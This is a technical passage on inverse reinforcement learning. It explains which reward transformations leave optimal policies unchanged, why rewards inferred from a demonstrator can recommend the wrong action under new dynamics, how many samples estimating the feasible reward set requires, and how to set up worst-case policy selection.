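Checking every pair of rewards is impossible, so Skalse and colleagues describe the pairs through transformations, which are changes to a reward that leave the evidence or the answer the same. Below, $R(s,a,s')$ is a reward for a transition and may depend on the next state, while $r(s,a)$ is a reward for an action in a state.

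### Scaling and constant shifts

Positive scaling replaces $R$ with $cR$ for some $c>0$. It multiplies every return by $c$, so every comparison between policies comes out the same in every environment. (The size of a loss does change, which matters to a pessimist who compares losses under different rewards.)

Unlike an optimal demonstrator, a soft-optimal one gives information about $c$, because the entropy bonus doesn't grow with the reward. For instance, doubling $r_{\text{A}}$ raises the probability of going left from 0.8 to 0.94. But the analyst must know the temperature to infer $c$ from these probabilities.

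A constant shift replaces $R$ with $R+c$. It adds $c/(1-\gamma)$ to the return of every infinite run, so it doesn't change the ranking of policies.

This argument fails if the agent can end the run. Suppose that the discount factor is 0.5 and that leaving a building gives a reward of 10 and ends the run, while each step inside gives no reward. The agent leaves at once. If we add $c$ to the reward for every step, leaving at once earns $10+c$ and staying forever earns $2c$, so the agent stays inside when $c$ is above 10.

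### Potential shaping

Designers of reinforcement learning systems often add bonuses for progress, to help an agent learn faster. A careless bonus can change what the agent learns to do. If an agent gets a bonus for each step towards a goal and pays nothing for steps away from it, it can collect bonuses for ever by walking back and forth. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known bugs in reward shaping to bonuses that do not come from a potential. Their theorem concerns bonuses that do:

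$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

The potential $\Phi$ can be any function of states. We can think of it as altitude, where the agent gains reward by climbing and loses it again by descending. The theorem is that $R$ and $R'$ have the same optimal policies.

The proof adds up the bonuses along a run. Over two steps, the agent receives

$$\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)+\gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big)=\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_0).$$

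The potential of the middle state cancels. The same happens to every intermediate state in a longer run, so the sum telescopes:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0).$$

With finitely many states, $\Phi$ is bounded, so the term $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)$ shrinks to zero as the run gets longer. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which the agent cannot affect. Every policy's value in a state $s$ and its action values there therefore change by $-\Phi(s)$. The differences between them, the advantages, stay the same, and they determine which policies are optimal.

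If a run can end, the potential has to be zero in the terminal states, since otherwise the last term doesn't vanish. This explains the building example, because a constant shift by $c$ is potential shaping with $\Phi=-c/(1-\gamma)$ in every state, including the terminal ones.

Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues (2022) prove in *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* that the theorem also holds for soft-optimal policies. The entropy bonuses depend on the policy, not the reward, so shaping still changes each policy's total by the same amount.

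In the telescoping argument, the intermediate potentials cancel along any path, whatever the dynamics, so potential shaping is harmless in every environment with the same discount factor. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* shows conversely that any kind of change other than potential shaping and positive scaling may lead to a suboptimal policy unless one assumes more about the environment. Skalse and Abate prove the related result that two rewards rank all probability distributions over whole runs from the same state in the same way if and only if they differ by potential shaping and positive scaling.

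### Redistribution and unreachable transitions

Someone who knows the environment can make further harmless changes. Suppose an action leads to a red room or a blue room with equal probability. A reward of 2 for reaching the red room and 0 for the blue room has the same expected value as a reward of 1 for either. Skalse and colleagues call such a change $S'$-redistribution, and its defining condition is

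$$\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)R'(s,a,s')=\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)R(s,a,s')\quad\text{for all } s,a.$$

Action values depend only on these averages, so redistribution leaves them unchanged. Conversely, two rewards with the same action values for some fixed policy must have the same averages. So even an analyst who knew all the action values could recover the reward only up to redistribution.

An impossible transition has probability zero and drops out of the average. Redistribution can therefore assign it any reward at all.

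The dynamics allow some transitions that start from states the agent can never reach. Changing the rewards for these transitions is harmless as long as the dynamics and the initial states stay the same. Recordings of the agent's behaviour don't constrain these rewards, because they never include the unreachable states. An engineer who has the trained network can still get evidence about them by feeding it an unreachable state and recording the action probabilities.

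### What each behaviour model leaves undetermined

The theorem of Cao and colleagues implies that, for a soft-optimal demonstrator with a known temperature, the feasible rewards on states and actions differ only by averaged potential shaping. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the reward can also depend on the next state, the only additional difference is redistribution. The same holds for Boltzmann-rational demonstrators.

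An optimal demonstrator leaves more rewards possible. Skalse and colleagues assume that it takes every optimal action with positive probability, so any action it avoids must be suboptimal. The penalty $c(s,a)$ on each avoided action must then be positive in the earlier construction from a free value function $V$, whereas before it could also be zero. This excludes the zero reward unless the demonstrator takes every action in every state. The construction fixes only the average reward over next states, so the distribution of reward across them remains undetermined here too.

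| Change to the reward | Optimal demonstrator | Soft-optimal demonstrator | Same best policies under new dynamics? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive scaling | Undetermined | Determined if the temperature is known | Yes |
| Constant shift | Undetermined | Undetermined | Yes, if runs never end |
| Potential shaping on transitions | Undetermined | Undetermined | Yes |
| Redistribution among next states | Undetermined | Undetermined | Not in general |
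| Changes to unreachable transitions | Undetermined from recordings | Undetermined from recordings | Not in general |
| Lowering the reward for a worse action | Undetermined | Determined | Not in general |

### Why the original environment is safe

Suppose an engineer recovers a reward from a soft-optimal demonstrator and wants to rank policies in the environment where the demonstrator acted. The rewards that fit the evidence differ only by potential shaping and redistribution. Potential shaping changes every policy's expected return by the same amount, the average of $-\Phi$ over the starting states, and redistribution doesn't change expected returns. All these rewards therefore rank the policies the same way, so the ambiguity is harmless for this use. Skalse and Abate show that these two changes and positive scaling are the only ones that preserve the ranking in a given environment.

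The engineer can pick any feasible reward, however strange, and optimise it there. In the example, even optimising the reward that adds 101.39 for going left and subtracts 100 for every step in A yields the policy that always goes left. This policy is also best under the demonstrator's true reward, and it does better than the demonstrator, who goes right a fifth of the time.

The return remains undetermined because raising $v(\text{Start})$ raises every policy's return by the same amount. A pessimist who judges policies by their lowest possible return must account for this shift even in the original environment, but it cancels when comparing two policies under the same reward.

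The analyst can recover the best policies in the original environment from an optimal demonstrator, provided the demonstrator takes every optimal action. Without this assumption the test fails, because the zero reward also fits the demonstrator who always goes left, and an engineer who optimises it may end up with a policy that goes right.

Even with the assumption, an optimal policy usually doesn't determine how the other policies rank. Someone who always orders tea when coffee and water are also available prefers tea, but we can't tell whether they prefer coffee to water. An engineer choosing between two imperfect policies would need to know how those two rank.

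### Why a new environment is not safe

The rewards $r_{\text{left}}$ and $r_{\text{A}}$ lead to opposite actions in the target environment, even though they appear to differ only by potential shaping, which is harmless in every environment. This happens because a reward of the form $r(s,a)$ contains the shaping term only as an average over the old dynamics.

When the shaping term belongs to transitions, an agent that takes action $a$ under the new dynamics $T'$ receives on average

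$$\gamma\sum_{s'}T'(s'\mid s,a)\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

The bonus adjusts to wherever the action now leads, and the potentials still cancel along the run. If the analyst has averaged the term into a reward for state-action pairs, the agent receives a fixed number instead, $\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, which still contains the old dynamics $T$. The difference between the two is

$$\gamma\sum_{s'}\big(T(s'\mid s,a)-T'(s'\mid s,a)\big)\Phi(s').$$

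It is zero for any action whose outcome hasn't changed, but generally nonzero for other actions. Because it can vary between actions, it can change which action is best.

In the example, shaping $r_{\text{left}}$ with a potential of −2.77 in A and zero elsewhere adds −1.39 for moving from Start to A and 1.39 for each step spent in A. In the original environment, going left always leads to A, so averaging gives left a total of $1.39-1.39=0$, and the averaged reward is $r_{\text{A}}$. The table adds the payment at Start to the discounted value of staying in the next state forever.

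| Reward in the target environment | Left, then B | Right, then A | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| $r_{\text{left}}$ | 1.39 + 0 | 0 + 0 | Left |
| $r_{\text{left}}$ shaped on transitions | 1.39 + 0 | −1.39 + 1.39 | Left |
| $r_{\text{left}}$ shaped, then averaged over the old dynamics ($r_{\text{A}}$) | 0 + 0 | 0 + 1.39 | Right |

The shaped reward and its average agree on every transition that was possible in the original environment. They differ only on going left into B and going right into A, which were both impossible there. Averaging is therefore a redistribution under the old dynamics, and this redistribution causes the harm.

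The same calculation works for every feasible reward $r(s,a)$ in the example. In the target environment, left leads to B, so its action value is $x_{\text{left}}+0.5\,v(B)$, while right has $x_{\text{right}}+0.5\,v(A)$. Substituting the earlier formulas for $x_{\text{left}}$ and $x_{\text{right}}$, which deduct $0.5\,v(A)$ and $0.5\,v(B)$ respectively, gives the advantage of left over right:

$$\log 4-\big(v(A)-v(B)\big).$$

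Half of the correction appears because the reward for left still includes the deduction for arriving in A, although left no longer leads there. The other half appears because the agent now reaches A by going right. The best action switches from left to right when A is worth 1.386 more than B. A soft-optimal agent in the target environment still goes left with a probability of about 0.60 if the difference is 1, and about 0.35 if it is 2.

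Adamczyk and colleagues derive the general form of this correction for rewards on states and actions. Let $v$ be the soft value function in the old environment, and define

$$\kappa(s,a)=\gamma\sum_{s'}\big(T'(s'\mid s,a)-T(s'\mid s,a)\big)v(s').$$

The soft-optimal policy for the new environment is the one an agent would choose if $\kappa$ were its only reward and it were penalized for departing from the old policy. The temperature sets the weight of the penalty. If $\kappa$ is zero everywhere, the two policies are the same. Adamczyk and colleagues also show that subtracting $\kappa$ from the reward makes the old policy soft-optimal in the new environment. A policy trained to be soft-optimal in a simulator is therefore also soft-optimal in the real environment for some reward, though perhaps not the one its designers care about.

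Not every free number in the feasible set is dangerous. A change to the reward stays hidden in both environments if some potential $\Phi$ produces it under the old dynamics and another potential $\Psi$ produces it under the new ones:

$$\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)=\gamma\sum_{s'}T'(s'\mid s,a)\Psi(s')-\Psi(s)\quad\text{for all } s,a.$$

Adamczyk and colleagues use a condition of this kind to determine when observing a demonstrator in two environments fails to identify the reward. In the example, the condition holds exactly when $\Phi(A)=\Phi(B)$. Therefore, only the difference $v(A)-v(B)$ is harmful, and an analyst can ignore $v(\text{Start})$ and the common level of $v(A)$ and $v(B)$.

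### Transitions that never happened before

The ambiguity grows when the reward can depend on the next state. In the target environment, left beats right by

$$R(\text{Start},\text{left},B)-R(\text{Start},\text{right},A)+0.5\big(v(B)-v(A)\big).$$

Both transitions in this formula were impossible in the original environment, so their rewards can be any numbers. Even an analyst who knew the exact values of A and B couldn't work out the best action.

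Skalse and colleagues prove that the dynamics need not change this drastically. Whatever number we choose for each action whose outcome probabilities have changed, however slightly, some redistribution of the true reward under the old dynamics gives all of these actions their chosen numbers as expected rewards under the new dynamics. The proof uses two linear equations per action, one fixing the expected reward under the old dynamics and one fixing it under the new. These equations always have a solution because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other. Redistribution doesn't change the action values under the old dynamics, so the problem affects every behaviour model that derives the policy from them, including optimality and soft optimality.

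However, the solution may require enormous rewards. In the earlier example, an action leads to a red or a blue room with equal probability and has an expected reward of 1. In the new environment, the probability of the red room is 51 per cent. Rewards of −5,049 for the red room and 5,051 for the blue room keep the old average at 1 and lower the new one to −100. If no reward could exceed 10 in absolute value, the new average would have to lie between 0.82 and 1.18. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee for unrestricted rewards, but a small change in the dynamics is much less risky if the analyst can justify a limit on the size of the rewards.

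When the dynamics change more, even modest rewards can be equivalent before the change and favour different behaviour after it. Skalse and Abate describe a grid with a slippery floor, where an agent that steps right lands in the cell to its right, the one above that, or the one below it, with equal probability. The other three directions work the same way. One reward could give 1 for each of the three rightward moves, while another gives −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal one, which also averages 1. If the values for the other directions are chosen so that their averages match too, the two rewards are equivalent on the slippery floor. On a dry floor, where every step goes straight, one of them favours going right and the other favours going left.

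### A different discount factor

The potentials cancel only if the discount factor in the shaping term matches the agent's own. Skalse and Abate show that a mismatch can also reverse the best action, even when the dynamics stay the same. Suppose an agent can go to a destination directly or through a stopover. Shaping with a potential of $X$ at the stopover adds $\gamma_1 X$ to the reward for arriving there and subtracts $X$ from the reward for moving on. These changes cancel if the agent's discount factor is $\gamma_1$, but if it is $\gamma_2$, they change the value of the stopover route by $(\gamma_1-\gamma_2)X$, and a large enough $X$ outweighs all other differences between the routes.

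Under the reward that gives 101.39 for left and −100 for each step in A, the better action in the original environment depends on the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.5, the future penalties are worth −100 at Start, and left is better by 1.39. With a discount factor of 0.6, they are worth −150, and right is better by 48.61.

### The form of the reward

An analyst can reduce the ambiguity by restricting what the reward may depend on. If it depends only on the current state, the two actions at Start must have the same reward, so the demonstrator must prefer left only because A is worth 2.77 more than B. Right is then the best action in the target environment under every feasible reward, and the ambiguity is harmless. If the reward can also depend on the action, some feasible rewards make left best and others make right best.

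Skalse and colleagues note that this kind of restriction can only reduce ambiguity, but that it requires assuming the true reward has the restricted form. In the example, the demonstrator's policy can't show whether that assumption is true, because a reward on states, on actions or on transitions can each produce a probability of 0.8 for going left.

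## Estimating the feasible set from observed behaviour

The formulas for the feasible set require the policy and the dynamics to be known. In practice, an analyst has to estimate both from samples of the demonstrator's actions and where they led. Using these estimates in the formulas gives an estimated feasible set, which may omit some rewards in the true set and include others outside it.

Suppose the analyst in the example watches the soft-optimal demonstrator leave Start 100 times and counts 80 moves to the left. The estimated advantage of left over right is again $\log 4\approx 1.39$, but it now has a standard error of 0.25. At 95 per cent confidence, the equation for the feasible rewards widens into a band:

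$$0.90\ \le\ x_{\text{left}}+x_A-x_{\text{right}}-x_B\ \le\ 1.88.$$

With 10,000 observations, the band runs from 1.34 to 1.44. More observations can make it arbitrarily thin, but three numbers will still be free.

If the demonstrator is optimal, the analyst only needs to learn which actions it ever takes, but a mistake about this changes the estimated set abruptly. After 100 moves to the left, a single move to the right would shrink the estimated set from a half-space to its boundary, where both actions are equally good. An action that the demonstrator takes on 5 per cent of its visits to a state has a 95 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 59 visits.

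### The distance between two sets of rewards

Metelli and colleagues measure the error of an estimated set $\hat{\mathcal R}$ by its Hausdorff distance from the true set $\mathcal R$:

$$D(\mathcal R,\hat{\mathcal R})=\max\Big\{\sup_{r\in\mathcal R}\,\inf_{\hat r\in\hat{\mathcal R}}d(r,\hat r),\ \ \sup_{\hat r\in\hat{\mathcal R}}\,\inf_{r\in\mathcal R}d(r,\hat r)\Big\}.$$

Here $d(r,\hat r)$ is the largest difference between the two rewards over all states and actions. The first term is the largest distance from a reward in the true set to the nearest reward in the estimated set, so it is large if the estimate misses part of the true set. The second term is the largest distance from a reward in the estimated set to the nearest reward in the true set, so it is large if the estimate contains rewards far from any feasible one. In the example, estimating the advantage of left as 1.60 instead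 of 1.39 gives a set at a distance of 0.05 from the true one, because changing each of the four rewards by 0.05 makes up the difference.

The distance is useful only if the rewards are bounded. The feasible set of an optimal demonstrator is a cone, so any gap between two such sets grows without limit as the rewards get larger. Metelli and colleagues therefore keep rewards between −1 and 1, so the distance is at most 2.

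If the estimated feasible set is close to the true one, worst-case returns computed from it are accurate. When the two sets are within $\varepsilon$ of each other, each reward function in one has a counterpart in the other that differs from it by at most $\varepsilon$ at every step. Over $H$ steps, replacing a reward function with its counterpart changes the return of any policy by at most $H\varepsilon$, whatever the dynamics. A policy's lowest return over the estimated set is therefore within $H\varepsilon$ of its lowest return over the true set, even in a target environment.

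Metelli and colleagues prove that small errors in the estimated dynamics cause only small errors in the feasible set. For each action in each state, they add up the errors in the next-state probabilities and multiply the sum by the number of steps remaining. If $\rho$ is the largest such product, the distance between the estimated and true sets is at most $2\rho/(1+\rho)$. With 12 steps remaining and a total error of 0.01, the bound is 0.21. A mistake about whether the demonstrator ever takes an action counts as an error of 1, which raises the bound to 1.85 for the same 12 steps.

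This stability can disappear if the analyst assumes that the reward depends only on the state, the restriction that removed the ambiguity in the example with Start, A and B. Suppose the demonstrator's action leads to a red room with probability 0.501 and otherwise to a blue room, while the other action leads to each room with probability 0.5. If the reward depends only on the room, the red room must be worth at least as much as the blue one. An analyst who estimates the first probability as 0.499 gets the opposite inequality. Metelli and colleagues show that in a case like this the true and estimated sets are at least 1 apart, however small the error in the dynamics. If the reward may also depend on the action, slightly raising the reward for the demonstrator's action makes it optimal again, so the estimated set still contains a reward close to the true one.

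### How many samples the whole set requires

Metelli and colleagues then ask how many samples an algorithm needs for its estimated set to lie within $\varepsilon$ of the true one with probability at least $1-\delta$. They assume an optimal demonstrator with a known policy and a simulator that the analyst can start in any state, with any action, at any step. For every algorithm that meets this standard, they construct a problem on which it needs an average number of samples of at least the order

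$$\frac{H^3SA}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(\log\frac1\delta+S\Big),$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, $S$ the number of states and $A$ the number of actions. With its constants, the bound is

$$\frac{1}{1024}\,\frac{H^3SA}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(\frac12\log\frac1\delta+\frac15S\Big),$$

and it holds for at least 9 states, 2 actions and 12 steps, with $\delta$ no larger than 1/32. In the smallest case it covers, with an accuracy of 0.1, the bound is about 10,700 samples, or about 50 for each combination of state, action and step. The table changes one quantity at a time.

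| Problem | Minimum average number of samples |
|---|---|
| 9 states, 2 actions, 12 steps, $\varepsilon=0.1$, $\delta=1/32$ | 10,700 |
| 4 actions | 21,500 |
| 18 states | 32,400 |
| 24 steps | 85,800 |
| $\varepsilon=0.05$ | 42,900 |
| $\delta=1/1000$ | 16,000 |

The number of samples needed grows slowly with the required confidence but quickly with the length of the task. If the dynamics are the same at every step, the analyst can pool samples from different steps, which reduces the $H^3$ factor in the bound to $H^2$. The bound is for the hardest problems of a given size, so a particular environment may need far fewer samples.

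The number of states appears twice in the formula, the second time because the analyst is estimating a whole set of rewards. To evaluate an action under one fixed reward, the analyst needs only the average value of the next state, and errors in the individual probabilities partly cancel. But the feasible set contains rewards that put high values on the next states whose probabilities the analyst has overestimated, so being accurate for every reward in the set requires knowing the full distribution over next states. To prove this, Metelli and colleagues use actions that slightly raise the probability of some next states and lower that of others. The algorithm has to tell these patterns apart, and the number of possible patterns grows exponentially with the number of states.

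A simple algorithm matches this lower bound up to logarithmic factors. In each round, it draws one sample for every combination of state, action and step, and it stops when the confidence intervals for the dynamics are narrow enough everywhere. However, the upper and lower bounds match only in how they grow. For the smallest case in the table, the algorithm's upper bound is billions of samples, which leaves a very wide range for the number actually needed.

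### Recordings that cover only what the demonstrator did

Often the only data available is a fixed set of recordings, with no simulator to restart and no demonstrator to question. *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) points out that the usual definition of the feasible set is impractical in this setting, because it requires the demonstrator to be optimal in every state, including states it never reaches. The paper instead requires only that the demonstrator's policy has the highest expected return from the starting states.

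Even this larger set is impossible to learn if the recordings leave some actions out, because whether the demonstrator's action was best depends on where the others would have led. Lazzati and colleagues therefore consider all dynamics $T'$ that agree with the data, write $\mathcal R(T')$ for the feasible set under each, and define

$$\mathcal R^{\cap}=\bigcap_{T'}\mathcal R(T'),\qquad \mathcal R^{\cup}=\bigcup_{T'}\mathcal R(T').$$

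The subset $\mathcal R^{\cap}$ contains the rewards feasible under all of these dynamics, and the superset $\mathcal R^{\cup}$ contains those feasible under at least one. The true feasible set lies between them. For a demonstrator that takes one action per state, Lazzati and colleagues prove that no larger subset and no smaller superset can be learned from such data.

Suppose the demonstrator always goes left, and the analyst knows that A and B are absorbing but has never seen where right leads. Right could lead to A, to B, or to either with some probability. It actually leads to B, so the true condition for feasibility is $x_{\text{left}}+x_A\ge x_{\text{right}}+x_B$. If it led to A, the condition would be $x_{\text{left}}\ge x_{\text{right}}$. A reward belongs to the subset if it satisfies both conditions and to the superset if it satisfies at least one.

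| Reward (all other payments zero) | Subset | True feasible set | Superset |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pays 1.39 per step | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Right pays 1 and A pays 3 per step | No | Yes | Yes |
| B pays 2 per step | No | No | Yes |

A worst-case reasoner needs the superset, because the guarantee holds only if the true reward is among those considered. Suppose the true reward is the one in the second row, and both actions lead to A in the target environment. Every reward in the subset makes left at least as good as right there, so a worst-case reasoner using the subset would consider left safe, but left loses 1 under the true reward. The superset contains this reward, and in general the lowest return over the superset is never higher than the return under the true reward.

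The drawback is extra caution. In an environment where right certainly leads to B, every reward in the true feasible set makes left at least as good as right. But the reward in the third row makes right better by 2. An analyst who has only recordings can't exclude this reward, since the demonstrator may have gone left because right didn't lead to B.

The subset has a further weakness if the recordings contain only the demonstrator's own actions. Lazzati and colleagues prove that every reward in the subset is then at least as high for the demonstrator's action as for any other action in the same state. The subset therefore excludes rewards under which the demonstrator gives up immediate reward to reach a better state. Data on where another action leads can remove this restriction if its next-state probabilities differ from those of the demonstrator's action.

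With limited data, the estimated superset can miss feasible rewards because the estimated dynamics are slightly wrong. The algorithm PIRLO, from the same paper, therefore computes values under all dynamics within a confidence region around the estimate. It keeps a reward in the superset if, in every state the demonstrator visits, the highest value the demonstrator's action could have is at least the lowest value each alternative could have. For the subset, it instead requires the lowest value of the demonstrator's action to be at least the highest value of each alternative. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimated superset contains the true feasible set and the estimated subset lies inside it.

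This safety requires more data. The bound on the number of recordings gains a term that grows with $H^6/(p_{\min}\varepsilon^2)$, where $p_{\min}$ is the lowest probability, under the policy that collected the data, of any step in the demonstrator's behaviour.

### Testing rewards one at a time

All these bounds grow with the number of states, which makes them too large to be useful for a robot with a camera. Researchers often deal with large state spaces by assuming that the dynamics and the reward are linear in a modest number of known features. In *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) prove that even under this assumption, and with unrestricted access to the demonstrator in any state, the number of samples of its behaviour needed to estimate the feasible set grows at least in proportion to the number of states. The feasible set also contains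 infinitely many rewards, so no algorithm can list them.

Their alternative is to test candidate rewards individually. The test measures how much return the demonstrator would lose under a candidate $r$:

$$\bar C(r)=\max_{\pi}J^{\pi}(r)-J^{\pi_E}(r),$$

where $J^{\pi}(r)$ is the expected return of $\pi$ under $r$ and $\pi_E$ is the demonstrator's policy. Lazzati and colleagues call this quantity the (non)compatibility of the reward. It is the demonstrator's regret under $r$, and it is zero exactly when $r$ is feasible.

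In their illustration, someone chooses a muffin over a cake and a bad vegetable soup. Her true reward is 1 for the muffin, 0.99 for the cake and −1 for the soup. If a candidate reward swaps the values of the muffin and the cake, choosing the muffin has a regret of 0.01. If a candidate assigns 1 to the soup and −1 to everything else, the regret is 2. The feasible set excludes both candidates, although the first is nearly right. A third candidate, with 0.99 for the muffin, 1 for the soup and −1 for the cake, also gives a regret of 0.01, but it is badly wrong about the cake and the soup. Compatibility measures how well a reward explains the choice of the muffin, but it does not resolve the ambiguity about the other options.

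The algorithm, CATY-IRL, first explores the environment without using a reward. Given a candidate reward, it then plans with the collected data to estimate the best possible return and uses the demonstrations to estimate the demonstrator's return. It accepts the candidate if the difference is below a threshold. With $d$ features, the numbers of exploration runs and demonstrations no longer depend on the number of states. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of exploration runs grows with $H^5d(d+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ and the number of demonstrations with $H^3d\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$.

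If the algorithm estimates every regret to within $\varepsilon$, a pessimist can set the threshold to $\varepsilon$, which accepts every feasible reward and no reward with a true regret above $2\varepsilon$. The pessimist must still search for the worst accepted reward, but the accepted rewards form a convex set when the algorithm computes both returns exactly, because the best return is a maximum of functions linear in the reward.

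In small environments, compatibility does not reduce the order of the number of samples needed if the analyst wants to be able to test every possible reward. Lazzati and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order as the one for estimating the whole feasible set. Testing only a few rewards named in advance avoids the second factor of $S$, but this does not help a pessimist, who has to search for the worst reward.

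A threshold also helps with demonstrators who make mistakes, because a rare mistake adds little to the regret. In *Reward Compatibility*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) define a feasible set for demonstrators whose regret lies in a known range $[L,U]$. Their algorithms need the same order of data as for optimal demonstrators. If $L$ is positive, the set excludes the zero reward, under which every policy has zero regret. The analyst has to know the range, though, and setting $U$ too low can exclude the true reward. The paper also extends the test to fixed recordings, but only for environments with finitely many states and actions.

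### Rates for soft-optimal demonstrators

The feasible set of a soft-optimal demonstrator depends on the logarithms of its action probabilities, which are hard to estimate for rare actions. If the demonstrator takes an action once in a thousand visits to a state, the analyst needs about 100,000 visits to estimate the logarithm of that action's probability with a standard error of 0.1.

Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, therefore assume that no action's probability falls below a fixed minimum. They fit a policy to one long recording by maximum likelihood and multiply its logarithm by the temperature. Of the rewards that fit this policy, they select the one with the smallest mean square, weighting states and actions by how often the demonstrator visits them in the long run. This rule is only a convention,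 like Ng and Russell's heuristic.

Their error bounds are still useful for estimating the whole set. If the dynamics are known, the true and estimated sets are parallel, because they differ only in the logarithm of the policy. The distance between the two selected rewards is then also the distance between the sets, measured in the same weighted mean square.

For $N$ recorded steps, Belomestny and colleagues show that the squared error falls at the rate

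$$\Big(\frac{\lambda^2A\,\tau}{N}\Big)^{2\beta/(d+2\beta)}$$

up to logarithmic factors. Here $d$ is the number of dimensions of the state, $\beta$ measures how smoothly action values vary between states, and $\tau$ is the time the demonstrator's behaviour takes to settle into its long-run pattern. They also prove that no method can improve on this dependence on $N$ by more than logarithmic factors. With $\beta=2$ and four dimensions, a hundred times more data cuts the squared error by a factor of 10. With 20 dimensions, the factor is only about 2.2.

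Learning is much faster if the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the squared error in the weights then falls in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ recorded trajectories, regardless of the state's dimension. The fitted agent's trajectories also differ from the demonstrator's, and the gap between this mismatch and the smallest one the features allow falls at the same rate. Earlier bounds on that gap fell only in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so cutting it tenfold could take a hundred times as much data instead of ten times as much.

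When the dynamics are deterministic and the demonstrator's reward is a weighted sum of the features, the expected squared error approaches $\lambda d/n$, where $\lambda$ is the temperature, $d$ the number of features and $n$ the number of trajectories. With a temperature of 1, ten features and 1,000 trajectories, this is 0.01. A lower bound of the same order shows the rate is the best possible in this case. When the dynamics are random, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any practical algorithm can be statistically optimal.

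Both papers measure errors in ways that give more weight to what the demonstrator's behaviour reveals. Belomestny and colleagues give little weight to states the demonstrator seldom visits, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give little weight to changes in the reward that hardly affect its behaviour. If a change has a weight of 0.0001, a squared error of 0.01 in their measure is compatible with an ordinary error of 10. Such a change may decide which action is best in a target environment, so a pessimist has to convert these results into a region of possible rewards that stays long in the poorly measured directions.

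### Human recordings and trained networks

An analyst studying human demonstrators has to estimate their policy from limited recordings, and people seldom face exactly the same situation twice. If the demonstrator is a trained network, an engineer can enter any state and read off the action probabilities, even those as small as one in a million, which no realistic amount of recording would reveal. The lower bound of Metelli and colleagues assumes a known policy, which is realistic in this case, and all the samples go towards learning the dynamics.

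This also removes the obstacle in large state spaces. Lazzati and colleagues prove that if the analyst knows the policy and the states it reaches, linear structure is enough to learn the feasible set with a number of exploration runs that does not depend on the number of states. If the analyst also knows the exact dynamics, for example from a simulator's code, no estimation error remains, but more than one reward can still explain the policy.

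Many networks end in a softmax layer, so their exact probabilities are positive for every action. The inequalities for an optimal demonstrator would then require all actions to be equally good. The engineer can avoid this by using the equations for a soft-optimal demonstrator or by testing rewards with a threshold on regret.

The test is convenient for networks because the engineer can run the policy in a simulator as often as needed to measure its return under a candidate reward. To estimate the best possible return, the engineer can train a new agent on the candidate. If that agent falls short of the optimum, the measured regret is too low and the test accepts too many rewards. This error is safe for a pessimist, who needs a superset of the feasible set.

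## Setting up the worst-case problem

To choose a policy for the target environment, a pessimist with a feasible set also needs a limit on the size of the rewards, a criterion for comparing policies, the dynamics of the target environment, and an optimisation problem that a computer can solve. None of these come from the demonstrator's behaviour. In the example with Start, A and B, changing the limit alone can change the recommended policy from always going left to going left about half the time.

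Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, put the problem in a general form. Suppose someone has to choose an object $x$, such as a policy, and let $L(r,x)$ be the loss this choice would cause if $r$ were the true reward. The robust choice minimises the largest loss over the feasible set $\mathcal R$:

$$\min_{x}\ \max_{r\in\mathcal R}\ L(r,x).$$

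Lazzati and Metelli use the largest loss because they assume the user knows only that the true reward is in the set, and has no probabilities for its members. They also use the remaining loss to measure how uninformative the evidence is.

For someone choosing a policy, there are two standard criteria. Let $J^{\pi}(r)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ under reward $r$ in the target environment. Maximin return picks the policy whose lowest return is highest, and minimax regret picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest:

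$$\max_{\pi}\min_{r\in\mathcal R}J^{\pi}(r),\qquad\qquad \min_{\pi}\max_{r\in\mathcal R}\Big[\max_{\pi'}J^{\pi'}(r)-J^{\pi}(r)\Big].$$

The analyst needs the target dynamics for both, because they determine which states a policy reaches and so what it earns.

### Why the rewards need a limit

Let $\Delta=v(A)-v(B)$ be the difference in value between A and B. In the target environment, where left leads to B and right leads to A, going left is worth $\log 4-\Delta$ more than going right. The demonstrator's behaviour doesn't constrain $\Delta$. If $\Delta$ is 1,000, going left loses about 999, and if $\Delta$ is −1,000, going right loses about 1,001. A policy that mixes the two actions loses a share of the corresponding amount in each case. Since $\Delta$ can be as large as we like in either direction, every policy has infinite worst-case regret.

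Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, prove that this can also happen with an optimal demonstrator. In their example, the demonstrator has three actions in the starting state and always takes the first. For each policy in the new environment, they construct feasible rewards that equal $k$ in some places and zero elsewhere, under which the policy's regret grows in proportion to $k$. Every policy then has infinite worst-case regret, so every policy counts as a solution.

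The feasible set of an optimal demonstrator is a cone, so a policy with a regret of 1 under some feasible reward has a regret of 1,000 under a thousand times that reward, which is also feasible. A policy's worst-case regret is therefore either zero or infinite, and it is zero only if the policy is optimal in the target environment under every feasible reward.

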